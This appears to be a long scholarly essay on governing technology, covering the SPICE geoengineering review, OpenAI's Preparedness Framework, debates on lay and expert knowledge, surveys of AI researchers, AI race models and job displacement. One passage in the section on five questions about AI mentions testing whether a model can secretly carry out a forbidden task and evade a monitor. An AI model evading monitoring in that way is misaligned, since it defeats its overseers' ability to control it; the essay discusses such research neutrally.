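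Most of SPICE was laboratory work and computer simulation, but it included one outdoor test, planned for mid-October 2011 at an air base in Norfolk. According to Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*, the team would have pumped water one kilometre up a hose hanging from a helium balloon. The engineers wanted to know how the balloon and its tether would behave. In Geoengineering Monitor's *SPICE put on ice* (2011), Watson says the test would have sprayed two bathtubs of water over a field and could not have affected the climate.

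Before the test could go ahead, it had to pass a "stage gate", a point at which a project stops until someone agrees that it may continue. An independent panel judged the team's answers to five criteria and advised the Research Councils, which took the decision. Fondazione Bassetti (2013), an Italian foundation that promotes responsible innovation, lists the criteria. The team had to show that it had

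1. identified the risks, managed them and brought them to an acceptable level;
2. complied with the relevant regulations;
3. explained the nature and purpose of the project clearly;
4. described possible applications and impacts, and arranged to review them;
5. found ways to understand the views of the public and of interested groups.

The first two are ordinary risk management, and a test with two bathtubs of water should cover them easily. Responsible innovation applies to the other three.

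The panel advised postponement, and the Councils put the test on hold. The reason for the decision is disputed. ETC Group, which campaigns against geoengineering, said that a protest letter it had organised stopped the test. Watson said the decision came from the independent review, whose members were worried that the team had not talked enough to environmental groups before announcing its plans. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the campaigners' anger was also evidence that the reviewers were right to worry about the lack of consultation.

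Then a patent application for the balloon technology became public. Nature's *A charter for geoengineering* identifies the applicants as Peter Davidson, a consultant who had advised at the workshop where SPICE began, and Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer and SPICE investigator. According to The Conversation's *Geoengineering trial cancelled*, they applied before anyone had proposed SPICE and told the funders before the £1.6 million grant was awarded. Some members of the team, however, learned the details only much later. The Conversation adds that the applicants wanted to protect the idea, not make money from it, and that nobody had suggested they acted improperly. Still, a project that had promised to study geoengineering in the public interest had to explain why one of its engineers might hold a patent on part of its equipment.

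In May 2012 the team called off the test. In a statement quoted in Scientific American's *Canceled*, Watson cited the patent and the lack of agreed rules for such experiments as factors. He found it hard to imagine a more environmentally harmless experiment, but thought it would be "somewhat premature" without such rules.

### What the review changed

If the review had considered only risk, the test would very probably have gone ahead in October 2011. The stage gate delayed it on other grounds, and during the delay the team learned about the patent, argued about the lack of rules and changed its mind. Fondazione Bassetti stresses that the researchers cancelled the test themselves, without orders from any outside body. If so, the review did more than veto the test, since it gave the team time and reasons to reconsider.

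This is still one case. Stilgoe and his co-authors conclude that their approach materially influenced SPICE's direction, but they worked alongside the project and helped to run the process they are judging. They may well be right, but the protest letter and the patent also put pressure on the project in the same direction, and there was no comparable project without a stage gate to compare it with.

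The review also changed less than the cancellation suggests. The laboratory work and the simulations continued. Stilgoe and his colleagues became involved after the Councils had funded the project, which they acknowledge as a limitation, so the panel never considered whether Britain should be studying this way of cooling the planet. The third criterion required the team to explain its purpose, which is easier than justifying it. The criteria also left out ownership, one of the main questions that critics say risk assessment omits. The patent came up by luck when somebody was preparing a presentation, even though the funders already knew of it.

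### A developer's safety framework

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems have their own stage gates. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and the April 2025 version is detailed enough to compare with SPICE.

SPICE and OpenAI differ first in what triggers a review. In SPICE, any outdoor test would have triggered one, however harmless, while at OpenAI the trigger is a dangerous capability. The company tests its models for such capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Such a threshold is easier to apply than a requirement to understand the public's views, because no set number of meetings shows that a team has met that requirement. It also makes sense to check, before consulting anyone, whether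 a model can help a novice make a biological weapon.

OpenAI adds a danger to this list only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. "Severe" can mean hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so mass unemployment might be severe enough. But job losses that build up over ten years, and that a government could relieve with benefits or retraining, would not meet the last criterion. Gradual disempowerment might meet it, since the fear is that people could not recover their influence, but might not be measurable.

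The two procedures also differ in who decides. An outside panel advised the Research Councils, which were not neutral because they had paid for the project. At OpenAI, everyone involved belongs to the company that wants to release the model. An internal safety group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a board committee can overrule the decision.

An OpenAI employee can ask why the company is building a system, but no step in the framework depends on the answer. The framework treats competition as a possible reason to relax its requirements. OpenAI may adjust them if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that, among other conditions, it says so publicly and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A responsible-innovation panel would have to ask whether the company should take part in the race at all, though a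 company that decided against it might not stay among the leaders for long.

### Trying it on AI

AI does not yet seem to have a well-documented case like SPICE, in which a project changed course after a review of this type. Governments have so far borrowed parts of anticipatory governance and responsible innovation, usually without using either name.

Independent experts drafted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, with contributions from more than 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups. Most of the leading American developers signed, though Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. In that chapter, developers of the most advanced models commit to assessing and reducing a set of serious risks. Participants therefore had a real chance to influence how a company manages the dangers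 of such a model, but no say in whether it should build one. The process was roughly equivalent to SPICE with only the first two criteria and a very long consultation about their wording.

The United States has rules for how federal agencies use AI, which the Biden administration introduced and the Trump administration largely kept. Agencies are supposed to consult the people a system will affect, but each agency decides how. An agency could ask claimants whether they want software to handle their cases, or it could only post a form on its website. The rules at least apply when an organisation adopts a system, which is when the questions about displacement arise, but it is not clear that such consultations have stopped any system from being adopted.

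### Private money and speed

The Research Councils could delay the SPICE test because the team needed their money and permission, but a company with its own investors needs neither. Scholars of responsible innovation know this, and a 2023 collection of articles, reviewed by Fondazione Bassetti, addresses how to establish the approach in industry and other competitive settings. A firm may adopt it voluntarily when it expects to gain customers or avoid a scandal, but it has little reason to let outsiders question a product that is its main source of income.

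Governments have some leverage over such firms because they buy a great deal of software, decide where data centres may go and license the professions that would use AI. A health service could refuse to buy a diagnostic system until its supplier had gone through a stage gate with patients and staff on the panel. This would work for the health service's own purchases but would not affect a race between companies whose best customers are elsewhere. To address the race, a legislature would have to impose the gate on all the competitors, and it would face the same difficulty as with any other rule against racing.

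Speed is also a problem. Seven months passed between the planned date of the SPICE test and its cancellation, and an AI developer can release several models in that time. A panel that started afresh with each model would always be a few releases behind. This worsens Collingridge's dilemma, because the period in which a technology is both understood and easy to change may be shorter than the review.

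One reply is that panels could review uses of AI instead of models. Whether a school should let software mark exams is much the same question whichever version it buys, so a panel could answer it once and revisit it when something important changed. Panels could also work to fixed deadlines. I think this reply succeeds for displacement, because employers, unions and professional bodies change slowly even when the software changes quickly. It helps much less with racing, where the important decision is often whether to train the next model, and a rival may make that decision before the panel has met.

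### The charge of a "social fix"

Some STS scholars question an assumption behind the objections so far, that responsible innovation would do good if it had more power. They draw on Luc Boltanski and Ève Chiapello's *The New Spirit of Capitalism*, which argues that capitalism survives by absorbing its critics' complaints. In the same way, they say, STS critics spent decades demanding that society be let into decisions about science, and governments eventually agreed. Officials used to justify innovation by the progress it would bring, and now they also promise that it will be ethical and inclusive. In their view, public participation has become a "social fix" that allows innovation to continue, and the belief that societies should pursue wellbeing mainly through new technology is as secure as before.

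They cite an international project to study all the world's species, whose leaders explained that having a committee on ethical and social questions was a way of showing "that you're being ethical". They also cite the European Union, which presented its ethical principles for AI as a distinctively European way to take part in the global AI race and as a help in building a single digital market. On this reading, ethics helped Europe justify entering the race. The Union could answer that a competitor with rules is better than one without them, which is true but does not change the race itself.

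SPICE is awkward for this critique because the procedure helped to stop a test that would otherwise have gone ahead. A defender could also point out that the European Commission gave "responsible research and innovation" a prominent place in its research funding and then played it down in the programme that began in 2021, which would be odd if the label made innovation easier to sell. Critics answer that the Commission kept most of the elements, such as ethics and citizen science, and no longer needed the name because the ideas had become routine. That may be so, but if the rise and the decline of a policy both count as signs that governments have absorbed it, it is hard to say what would count against the theory. Its proponents present it as an interpretation of recent history and do not claim to have proved it.

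A fairer test would be to compare funders who use stage gates with funders who don't, counting how many projects each redirects or cancels, and at what stage. If the reviews improved only how projects were presented to the public, the critics would have a strong case. It would also matter whether a funder kept using stage gates after they had set back a project, as they did with SPICE.

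## Expertise and the limits of lay input

Anyone who wants more people to take part in decisions about technology has to say which people and which decisions. Patients on a health service's panel may have good reasons to refuse a diagnostic system, but few of us would let them vote on whether it misses 2 or 4 per cent of tumours. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, thought that their own field, STS, could no longer explain why such a question should not be put to a vote.

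### Legitimacy and extension

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, divide the history of the field into three waves, which they acknowledge is a simplification. In the first, during the 1950s and 1960s, social scientists mostly took the authority of science for granted and tried to explain its success. From the early 1970s, second-wave researchers showed that evidence alone does not end scientific disputes, and that people without qualifications sometimes know things professionals have missed. This work dealt with the "problem of legitimacy", which is that the public may reject decisions that officials base on the advice of a few accredited experts. But it created a "problem of extension", which is how far participation in technical decisions should reach. If scientists have no special access to the truth, it is hard to say why their view of a vaccine should count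 for more than anyone else's.

Policymakers can rarely wait for scientists to agree. Scientists may need decades, while a minister has to say this month whether people should eat British beef. She must choose whom to listen to before anyone knows who is right. Collins and Evans propose a third wave of science studies to help her choose based on who has relevant expertise, which she can try to judge at the time.

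They admitted that secretive experts were still the more pressing problem in practice, and that too much participation was at most a problem for the future. A later essay in *Nature* by Collins describes a case where too much participation was a real danger. Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, claimed that nobody had proved that antiretroviral drugs reduce the transmission of HIV from mother to child, and pointed out that some scientists called the drugs poisonous. Collins thought Mbeki was logically right, since some doubt always remains, but wrong for all practical purposes. STS scholars are very good at finding such doubts, but a government can't decide what to do from those doubts alone.

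### Farmers as experts

Collins and Evans draw their main categories of expertise from their own working experience. A sociologist who spends years among physicists may gain interactional expertise, which is enough knowledge to discuss a detector intelligently with the people who build it. The physicists have contributory expertise, which means they can add to the science itself. Both kinds come from experience, not certificates. The few physicists who search for gravitational waves have the same degrees as thousands of others, and their experience of doing that work sets them apart.

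For Collins and Evans, a chemist who comments on nuclear reactors counts as a member of the public, while someone who left school at 15 may be an expert. They apply this view to Wynne's Cumbrian sheep farmers, whom other scholars had treated as proof of "lay expertise". Collins and Evans reject the phrase as a contradiction. In their view, Cumbria had two groups of experts, one without certificates. The farmers knew how sheep behave on the fells, and the government's scientists should have learned enough about farming to use that knowledge. If the scientists were unwilling, a go-between such as a Greenpeace scientist, or Wynne himself, might have put the farmers' points in terms harder to ignore.

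The farmers also had rights, because they owned the sheep. To show that these rights are separate from expertise, Collins and Evans imagine that London financiers had bought all the farms just before Chernobyl and kept the farmers on as managers. The right to object to losing the flock would have passed to the financiers, but the farmers would still have been the ones who knew that sheep won't eat straw.

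They therefore separate a technical phase of a decision, in which people contribute because of what they know, from a political phase, in which people contribute because the outcome affects them or because they are citizens. An owner can take part in the political phase through a lawyer or an opinion poll, but a lawyer cannot exercise a shepherd's skill on the shepherd's behalf in the technical phase.

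This explains the scientists' mistakes better than a general belief in public wisdom does, since a Cumbrian bank clerk would probably have known no more about feeding sheep than the scientists did. It also accommodates the farmers' distrust of Sellafield. Collins and Evans use "discrimination" to mean the ability to judge a claim by the record and interests of whoever makes it, and they think the farmers had an unusual amount of it after years of dealing with the plant. The theory is weaker on which fields deserve a hearing. It excludes astrologers, however experienced, because their work has no connection with accepted science, and Collins and Evans admit that they have little to add to this.

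### When fewer people should judge

A theory of expertise should sometimes recommend less participation. One of the two crashes Collins and Evans offer as examples took place in July 1984, when Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board drove a train at high speed into a flask used for transporting spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived in front of spectators and television cameras, and the Board's chairman said that anyone not convinced by this would not be convinced by anything. Other experts noticed that the Board had taken the wheels off the flask's wagon and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact. The wheels could have dug into the ground and made the impact worse, and a rail could have pierced the flask.

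That December, American agencies crashed a remote-controlled airliner to test a fuel meant to prevent fires. The plane burned, and newspapers called the fuel a failure. Specialists thought the result was much less clear, because the crash was more violent than planned and some passengers could have escaped. Both times, viewers lacked the knowledge to interpret what they saw.

The crashes show how easily a demonstration can mislead people, but they are poor evidence against participation, because nobody had asked the viewers what to test. Collins and Evans themselves wanted experts from environmental and safety groups among the judges. Reporters who watch a company's chatbot refuse ten dangerous requests are in much the same position as the people who watched the train, and they would need someone to tell them which requests the company left out.

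### The replies

Several STS scholars answered in the same journal in 2003. Rip (2003), in *Constructing Expertise*, criticised starting from "core-sets", the small groups of specialists who settle a scientific controversy. This starting point matters because people in disputes about pesticides or AI often fight over who belongs in the argument, whereas there is rough agreement about who belongs in an argument about gravitational waves.

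In *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003), Jasanoff argued that people acquire and use expertise within particular institutions and political cultures, so a theory cannot identify the experts first and bring in politics afterwards. On this view, participation is partly a way for citizens to hold experts to account, which they can do without being experts themselves.

In *Seasick on the Third Wave?*, Wynne (2003) thought his critics had mistaken his subject. According to the working paper *Crossing Boundaries*, he wanted society to engage with science "upstream", before anyone applies it. In 2008 Wynne explained that he had claimed that people know more than experts think, and that they know some relevant things better than experts do. He had never claimed that the public knows better than scientists. His main concern was still who decides what a public issue is about, and he would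 not leave that decision to specialists, certified or not.

Collins and Evans replied to their critics in *King Canute meets the Beach Boys* (2003), and Collins, Weinel and Evans set out what the programme means for policy in *The politics and policy of the Third Wave* (2010). They opposed "technological populism" and recommended answering as many technical questions as is reasonable, and publicising the answers as widely as possible, before making the decision, which is always political. On this account experts advise but never rule, which rebuts the charge that the third wave would bring back government by scientists.

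In a related exchange in 2008, Darrin Durant argued that Wynne had replaced one division between experts and the public with another, in which ordinary people question their own assumptions and experts cannot. Wynne replied that the difference comes from people's situation, not their nature, because those with less power have to examine their position more carefully. He described a Cumbrian farmer whose brother worked at Sellafield. Blaming the plant for the contamination would strain the farmer's relations with his family and neighbours, but not blaming it would put him at odds with farming friends elsewhere who did, and he talked openly about being torn. The interview shows that this farmer was reflective. To show that power makes people less reflective, Wynne would also need to know what Sellafield's scientists said in private, since some of them may have been torn too.

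### Who decides what the question is

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Wynne leaves technical estimates to specialists, and Collins and Evans accept that specialists working on GM crops or BSE may not have been asked the questions that worry the public. They disagree about whether defining the question belongs to the technical phase. Collins and Evans treat it as a political matter, separate from the experts' job of answering the question. Wynne says the two are never so clearly separate, because experts and officials keep defining the issue while they do the technical work, and then present the result to the public as pure science.

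Suppose a council wants to know whether a program that sorts housing applications is accurate. Of 1,000 applications, 50 are urgent. A program that marks every application as not urgent will be 95 per cent accurate but miss every family in an emergency. A tester who chooses overall accuracy as the measure has decided that an urgent case counts for no more than any other. The councillors may see only the 95 per cent figure and never learn about that choice.

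Wynne is right that this decision about values took place during technical work. But Collins and Evans are right that once the council has chosen a measure, how many urgent cases the program misses is not something to vote on. They also say, about local planning, that expertise and politics may be impossible to separate in practice, although one can still distinguish them in analysis. The two phases are therefore more useful for sorting arguments than as a timetable. The tester should be able to go back to the council and ask which mistakes matter most, and the council should be able to ask what the tester assumed.

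Opponents with enough money could reopen every measure until the project was abandoned. Wynne says institutions should exclude a public concern only if they give reasons they can be held to account for, but he does not say who settles the dispute when people reject those reasons.

### Five questions about AI

Whether a model can evade monitoring, for example, is a technical question. Researchers can give the model a forbidden task to carry out in secret and count how often the monitor catches it. Only people who have run such experiments have contributory expertise, so most computer scientists count as members of the public on this question. However, many of the specialists work for the companies whose models they test. Collins and Evans say that their paper is not about whether scientists are trustworthy, so it can help a regulator decide whom to consult, but not how much to trust the answers.

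Whether the software will catch the mistakes that staff catch now is also a technical question, but many of the experts on it have no formal qualifications. A clerk in a benefits office may know that applicants regularly misread one question on a form, and that a sudden fall in declared income usually means a missing payslip. She is in the same position as the farmers. An employer who leaves her out of the trial wastes her knowledge, whether or not she has a right to be consulted.

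Collins and Evans would probably class the question of how many jobs will disappear in the next ten years as "reflexive historical science". They use the term for subjects such as global warming, where specialists cannot expect to reach agreement soon and the outcome depends partly on what people decide to do. The number of jobs lost will change if a government taxes automation or unions bargain over it. An economist can say what is likely under each policy, but a single forecast also requires a guess about what governments and unions will do.

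It is harder to say who has the expertise to answer "If this company stopped, would its rivals go ahead?" People inside the companies know most about their rivals' plans, but they also benefit if everyone believes the answer is yes. Each company is also more likely to continue if it expects the others to, so the answer depends partly on what the companies believe it is. Diplomats and competition lawyers know how rivals have reached agreements in other fields, which is relevant expertise that AI engineers mostly lack.

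Whether a kind of work should be automated is a question for the political phase. Facts about errors, costs and job losses are relevant to the question but do not settle it. An engineer who says that a school ought to let software mark its exams is giving the opinion of one well-informed citizen. Teachers and pupils have a claim to be heard because the decision affects them, even if they know nothing about how the software works.

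A defender of the third wave could say that this sorting gives critics of risk framing what they want, because it shows plainly which questions are not for experts. Wynne would probably answer that institutions treat the questions very unequally. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a procedure only for questions about danger, and people can easily mistake a reassuring answer to those for permission to automate.

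### What AI researchers think of the public

How AI researchers see the public affects whether such questions reach the public. In June and July 2024, STS researchers at University College London surveyed people who had recently written papers on AI, and published the first results in *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025). They found that AI researchers tend to have a deficit model of the public and want it involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning they are happier for people to discuss how to use a system than whether to build it.

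The later paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), reports that the team invited 99,516 authors and received usable answers from 4,260, or about 4 per cent. The stated response rate of 7.6 per cent includes everyone who started the survey. Some 77 per cent of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the survey provides less evidence about the companies that build the largest models.

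When the team asked people what one thing about AI worried them most, 7.1 per cent of those who answered mentioned jobs, 3.9 per cent the concentration of power, 1.0 per cent human disempowerment and 0.2 per cent international competition. Only a handful of people, 0.1 per cent, mentioned a lack of public involvement. Nearly a quarter mentioned some form of misuse or overuse. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a familiar attitude that the technology is neutral and any trouble comes from its users.

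Only 3.4 per cent of the researchers surveyed named existential risk as their greatest worry, and O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention that risk gets. The figure depends on how they sorted the answers, since "alignment and control" was a separate category with another 4.0 per cent. The question also asked for only one worry, so a researcher who took extinction seriously but thought misuse more urgent was not counted. The answers date from 2024, when AI systems could do much less than they can now.

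The label "deficit model" also needs care. Many respondents, in both companies and universities, agreed that most people do not understand the potential risks of AI and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. The first belief may be true, and it is not a claim about why people object to AI. Collins and Evans would reject the second, because a specialist in image recognition has no special knowledge of labour markets or arms races.

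Other answers are less consistent with this picture. Two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects, and a majority thought industry had too big a role in setting research priorities. These researchers were evidently willing to question who controls AI, though few seem to have thought of the public as a remedy. This may be partly because many thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable. Some 51 per cent agreed that it is, although the survey did not define the term, and people who believe this may see little point in asking citizens whether to build it.

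### What members of the public add

O'Donovan and colleagues compared some of their results on researchers' views with British public opinion surveys from 2023. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries, but it gives some idea of what each group notices. Both groups put disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime at the top of AI's possible harms. The public's next concern was worse customer service, while the researchers' was reduced social interaction. Customers know about customer service from experience, and Collins and Evans count the users of widely used technologies such as cars and computers as a source of real expertise about them. The public also cared more than researchers did about whether an AI system's decisions can be explained, perhaps because they are subject to those decisions.

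Some answers also suggested that the public lacked knowledge. Twenty-five per cent of the public said they did not know on what terms companies may train AI on other people's text and images, compared with 5 per cent of researchers. Thirty-six per cent of the public, but under 1 per cent of researchers, thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives. Some of that 36 per cent may not have heard of the medical uses, while others may have heard of them but doubted that people like themselves would benefit, and a survey can't distinguish between these groups.

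Longer discussions can, because participants have time to learn and to explain themselves. The People's Panel on AI, a small group of the public who followed events around Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, asked for citizens to have a central place in decisions about AI. Almost no researcher named that subject as a main worry. The panel's members may think more highly of panels than most people do, because they had just spent days on one.

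*Making good* (O'Keeffe, Kambo and colleagues, 2025), a study of what AI for the public good would mean to diverse British communities, went further in sharing control. Community researchers helped to design the study and analyse the results, and the report credits them as co-authors. They could therefore influence the choice of research questions, which is the power Wynne thinks citizens usually lack. They could also do the translating that Collins and Evans wanted for the Cumbrian farmers, since they understood both the research and the participants.

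However, such influence may end with the study. Levidow (2007), in *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries*, examined five exercises in which Danish, German, French and British bodies invited people to assess agricultural biotechnology between 1987 and 2003. Some participants wanted to discuss other futures for farming. By his account, the organisers separated scientific questions from policy and expert roles from lay ones, and marginalised these participants' efforts. The exercises helped to hold governments to account for how they regulated the crops, but not for the choice to promote them. Levidow relied mainly on other people's reports and writes as a critic of that choice, so the organisers might describe the exercises differently. If he is right, the organisers separated science from policy much as the third wave recommends, but without a political phase in which anyone had to answer the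 remaining questions.

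## What a hazard model of racing and displacement leaves out

If nobody has to answer the questions that experts set aside, it matters more which questions their analysis covers. The weakest version of the framing critique is that expert analysis omits questions about purpose, ownership and control. One can check this for AI because researchers have published models of both racing and displacement.

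### Hazard, event, consequence

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes how six kinds of AI catastrophe could happen. For each one, Chin names a hazard, an event through which it does damage, and a consequence, and draws a flowchart of the steps in between. In the pathway for biological weapons, the hazard is an AI model with dangerous biological abilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The flowchart shows where people could intervene, upstream by limiting what the model can do and downstream by preparing for a pandemic.

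Chin assigns no probabilities or severities to any of this, so Stirling's complaint about falsely precise numbers doesn't apply. If something is missing, it must be because of how Chin divides up the problem.

Displacement appears in the pathway for gradual loss of control, which follows a scenario of gradual disempowerment. The hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is that AI displaces human labour, and the consequence is that humans lose autonomy. Along the way, people lose the jobs that supported them and can no longer afford basic necessities. Chin thinks this risk would be difficult to manage upstream because the capability is largely desirable. Most of the effort would have to come downstream, in managing how AI enters society and making sure people's social and economic needs are met.

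The analysis still involves purpose to some extent, because whether a capability is desirable is a question about purpose. Chin answers that question in a single sentence, but the answer depends on the use. The same model might help a nurse write up her notes or allow a hospital to employ fewer nurses, and patients could reasonably want the first and not the second. If "the capability" covers both, anyone who objects to one use seems to be objecting to a generally useful technology.

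The summary also leaves out employers, describing AI as doing the displacing. This shorthand hides the thousands of separate decisions that make up displacement, and the question of who should take part in them. Chin's historical parallel hides them too. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped to wipe almost $1 trillion off US shares, which fell and recovered within half an hour. Chin uses the crash to show that the slow spread of automation can end in a sudden failure, but displacement may proceed through a long series of staffing decisions without ever causing one.

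None of this follows from the format alone. Chin admits that choosing the hazard is somewhat subjective, and explains the preference for model capabilities partly by noting that leading AI companies test for them. Elsewhere, the paper treats other things as hazards, such as data centres that use a lot of energy. An analyst could therefore treat employers' freedom to replace staff without their agreement as the hazard, and the upstream measure would be a right to bargain over automation. Or the hazard could be most households' dependence on wages, and the upstream measure would be another source of income, perhaps from shares in automated companies. The event and the consequence would be the same in both cases. The format has room for questions about control and ownership, but someone has to include them at the start, and the habit of starting from what a model can do makes this less likely.

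Chin's smaller classification of risks by "reach" has a similar effect. A risk is internalised if the harm falls mainly on those directly involved in the activity and externalised if it spills over onto others. Chin classes environmental damage as externalised and gradual loss of control as internalised. The internalised label may fit a dismissed clerk, who was involved in the business, but it doesn't fit a school-leaver whom nobody hires. The label matters because Chin recommends impact assessments and ways of accounting for spillovers only for externalised risks. However, Chin also classes gradual loss of control as non-linear, and the measures listed for non-linear risks include regulation that focuses on the structural constraints and dependencies that prevent harm.

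Racing fits the hazard format worse than displacement does. In Chin's pathway for geopolitical risk, an AI race raises tension between countries, and the tension leads to war. The hazard is a "destabilized geopolitical environment", and the event could be anything. Chin says that choosing the hazard and event is less straightforward here, and concludes that risk management should focus on relations between countries rather than on the development of AI. The flowchart includes the race only as the cause of the hazard, one step before the analysis begins. A government that followed this advice would try to stop the race from ending in war, but nothing in the advice would lead it to consider whether to race.

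### A race that nobody can leave

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled the race itself mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winning project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

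Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose a safety level of s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that exceeds 1.

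An example with two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1 shows where the formula comes from. Both teams start at complete safety with an even chance of winning, and a win is worth 1 and a loss nothing. If one team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01, which raises its expected payoff by about 0.01. The cut also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team makes the cut. The rival reasons in the same way, and both keep cutting until their safety reaches 0.5. Half of all wins then end in disaster, so a win is worth only half as much, and the gain from a further cut of 0.01 would fall to 0.005, equal to the loss.

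The probability of disaster is now 50 per cent. Each team has an expected payoff of 0.25, because it has an even chance of winning and the winner's project has an even chance of succeeding. If both had stayed at complete safety, each would have had an expected payoff of 0.5, so both are worse off even though neither made a mistake.

If enmity falls to 0.5, beating the rival matters half as much. The gain from a first cut in safety would then only equal the loss, so neither team makes one and there is no disaster. With five teams and enmity back at 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

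What the teams know also matters, as the probabilities of disaster for two teams with µ = 1 show:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes risks. If everyone can see that the second team is only 0.2 behind in capability, that team can win by setting its safety just over 0.2 below the leader's. With enmity at 1, this is worth doing as long as the leader's safety is above 0.2, so the leader has to lower its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead.

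Enmity, information, the number of teams and the importance of capability can all vary in this model, and Armstrong and his colleagues draw a remedy from each. They recommend building trust between teams, encouraging teams to merge or agree on common aims, sometimes keeping capabilities secret, and steering research towards methods that give careless teams little advantage.

The model also assumes that no team can leave the race. Even if every team chooses complete safety, one of them still builds the AI. The prize is worth 1 whoever wins it and whatever they do with it, so a system that worked perfectly and put half the workforce out of a job would count as a success. Only the teams have anything to gain or lose. A disaster that ruined the teams and one that killed everybody would both be worth 0 to the teams, so they would take the same precautions against either. Armstrong and his co-authors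 built the model to find ways of making a disaster less likely, so they plainly care about everybody else, but in the model nobody else's losses affect what the teams do.

The advice about mergers shows how this kind of omission can matter. In the model, merging five teams into two lowers the probability of disaster from 80 to 50 per cent and has no drawbacks. But mergers would also leave fewer people in control of a very powerful technology. A government might still decide that they were worth it, but it would have to weigh the danger of concentrated control against the danger of a race, and the model covers only the race.

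### Displacement as a systemic risk

Neither Chin's pathways nor the race model was meant to be a full account of AI's effects on society. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had the broader task of summarising the science for governments. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and puts labour market effects under systemic risks, alongside risks to human autonomy. Racing has no section of its own among the risks.

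Bengio and colleagues call job losses a risk, but their discussion is not especially narrow. They report an estimate that AI could do or help with some of the tasks in around 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 per cent in emerging ones. Studies in Denmark and the United States have found no effect on overall employment so far, but other research found falling employment among young workers in the American jobs most exposed to AI. Bengio and colleagues also say that AI may move income from workers to shareholders, and that rich countries will probably benefit sooner than poor ones. They even address the purpose of AI, mentioning that institutions can steer developers towards AI that creates work for people instead of replacing them.

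They leave out who decides. They describe the central challenge for policymakers as supporting workers through disruption without holding back productivity. The possible measures include slowing deployment so that workers can adapt, favouring AI that complements people, monitoring employment and wages, and retraining, though studies of retraining show mixed results. They don't discuss whether workers should have a say before an employer automates, or own part of what replaces them. In a separate chapter on managing risks, they mention consulting affected communities, but as a way to help experts identify likely risks.

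Bengio and his colleagues make no policy recommendations, so their omission of bargaining does not mean they reject it. However, they describe retraining without recommending it and could have described bargaining in the same way.

They are more open about another omission. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition leaves these out to concentrate on dangers at the frontier of AI capabilities. It refers readers to other assessments of AI's broader effects, including one by a United Nations scientific panel. The omission matters little if such bodies assess these effects and governments listen to them.

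### The same job losses described twice

To compare the two approaches, suppose an insurer employs 200 claims handlers in a town with few other large employers. It plans to replace 120 of them with AI and expects to save £4 million a year. An analyst could work through Chin's three headings, or could ask Jasanoff's questions about purpose, vulnerability, distribution and learning.

| Question | Answer for the insurer | Remedy it suggests |
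|---|---|---|
| What is the hazard? | Software that can process claims | Restrict it (unlikely, because it is useful) |
| What is the event? | 120 people lose their jobs | Phase in the change and retrain staff |
| What is the consequence? | They lose income and independence | Benefits or a basic income |
| What is the purpose? | To clear a backlog of simple claims | Use the software on simple claims and keep the staff for the rest |
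| Who will be hurt? | Staff who can't move away, and customers with unusual claims | Larger payments to those staff, and a right to have a person review a claim |
| Who benefits? | Shareholders, unless premiums fall | Share the savings through lower premiums or a shorter working week |
| How can anyone know? | Managers and staff may judge the same trial differently | A trial that both assess before anyone is dismissed |

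The two lists of remedies overlap. A careful risk analyst would notice that some staff will find it harder than others to get new jobs, and might propose larger payments for them. The clearest difference comes from asking what the software is for. Someone who starts with the software and the job losses will look for ways to soften them. If the insurer's real problem is a backlog, it may not need to dismiss anyone, and an analyst who asks about purpose is much more likely to discover this.

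But the chief executive might honestly reply that the purpose is to save £4 million. Asking the question then exposes the conflict without resolving it, and the argument moves on to who should get the money. This is still some progress, because staff can bargain over £4 million more easily than over a forecast of their loss of autonomy.

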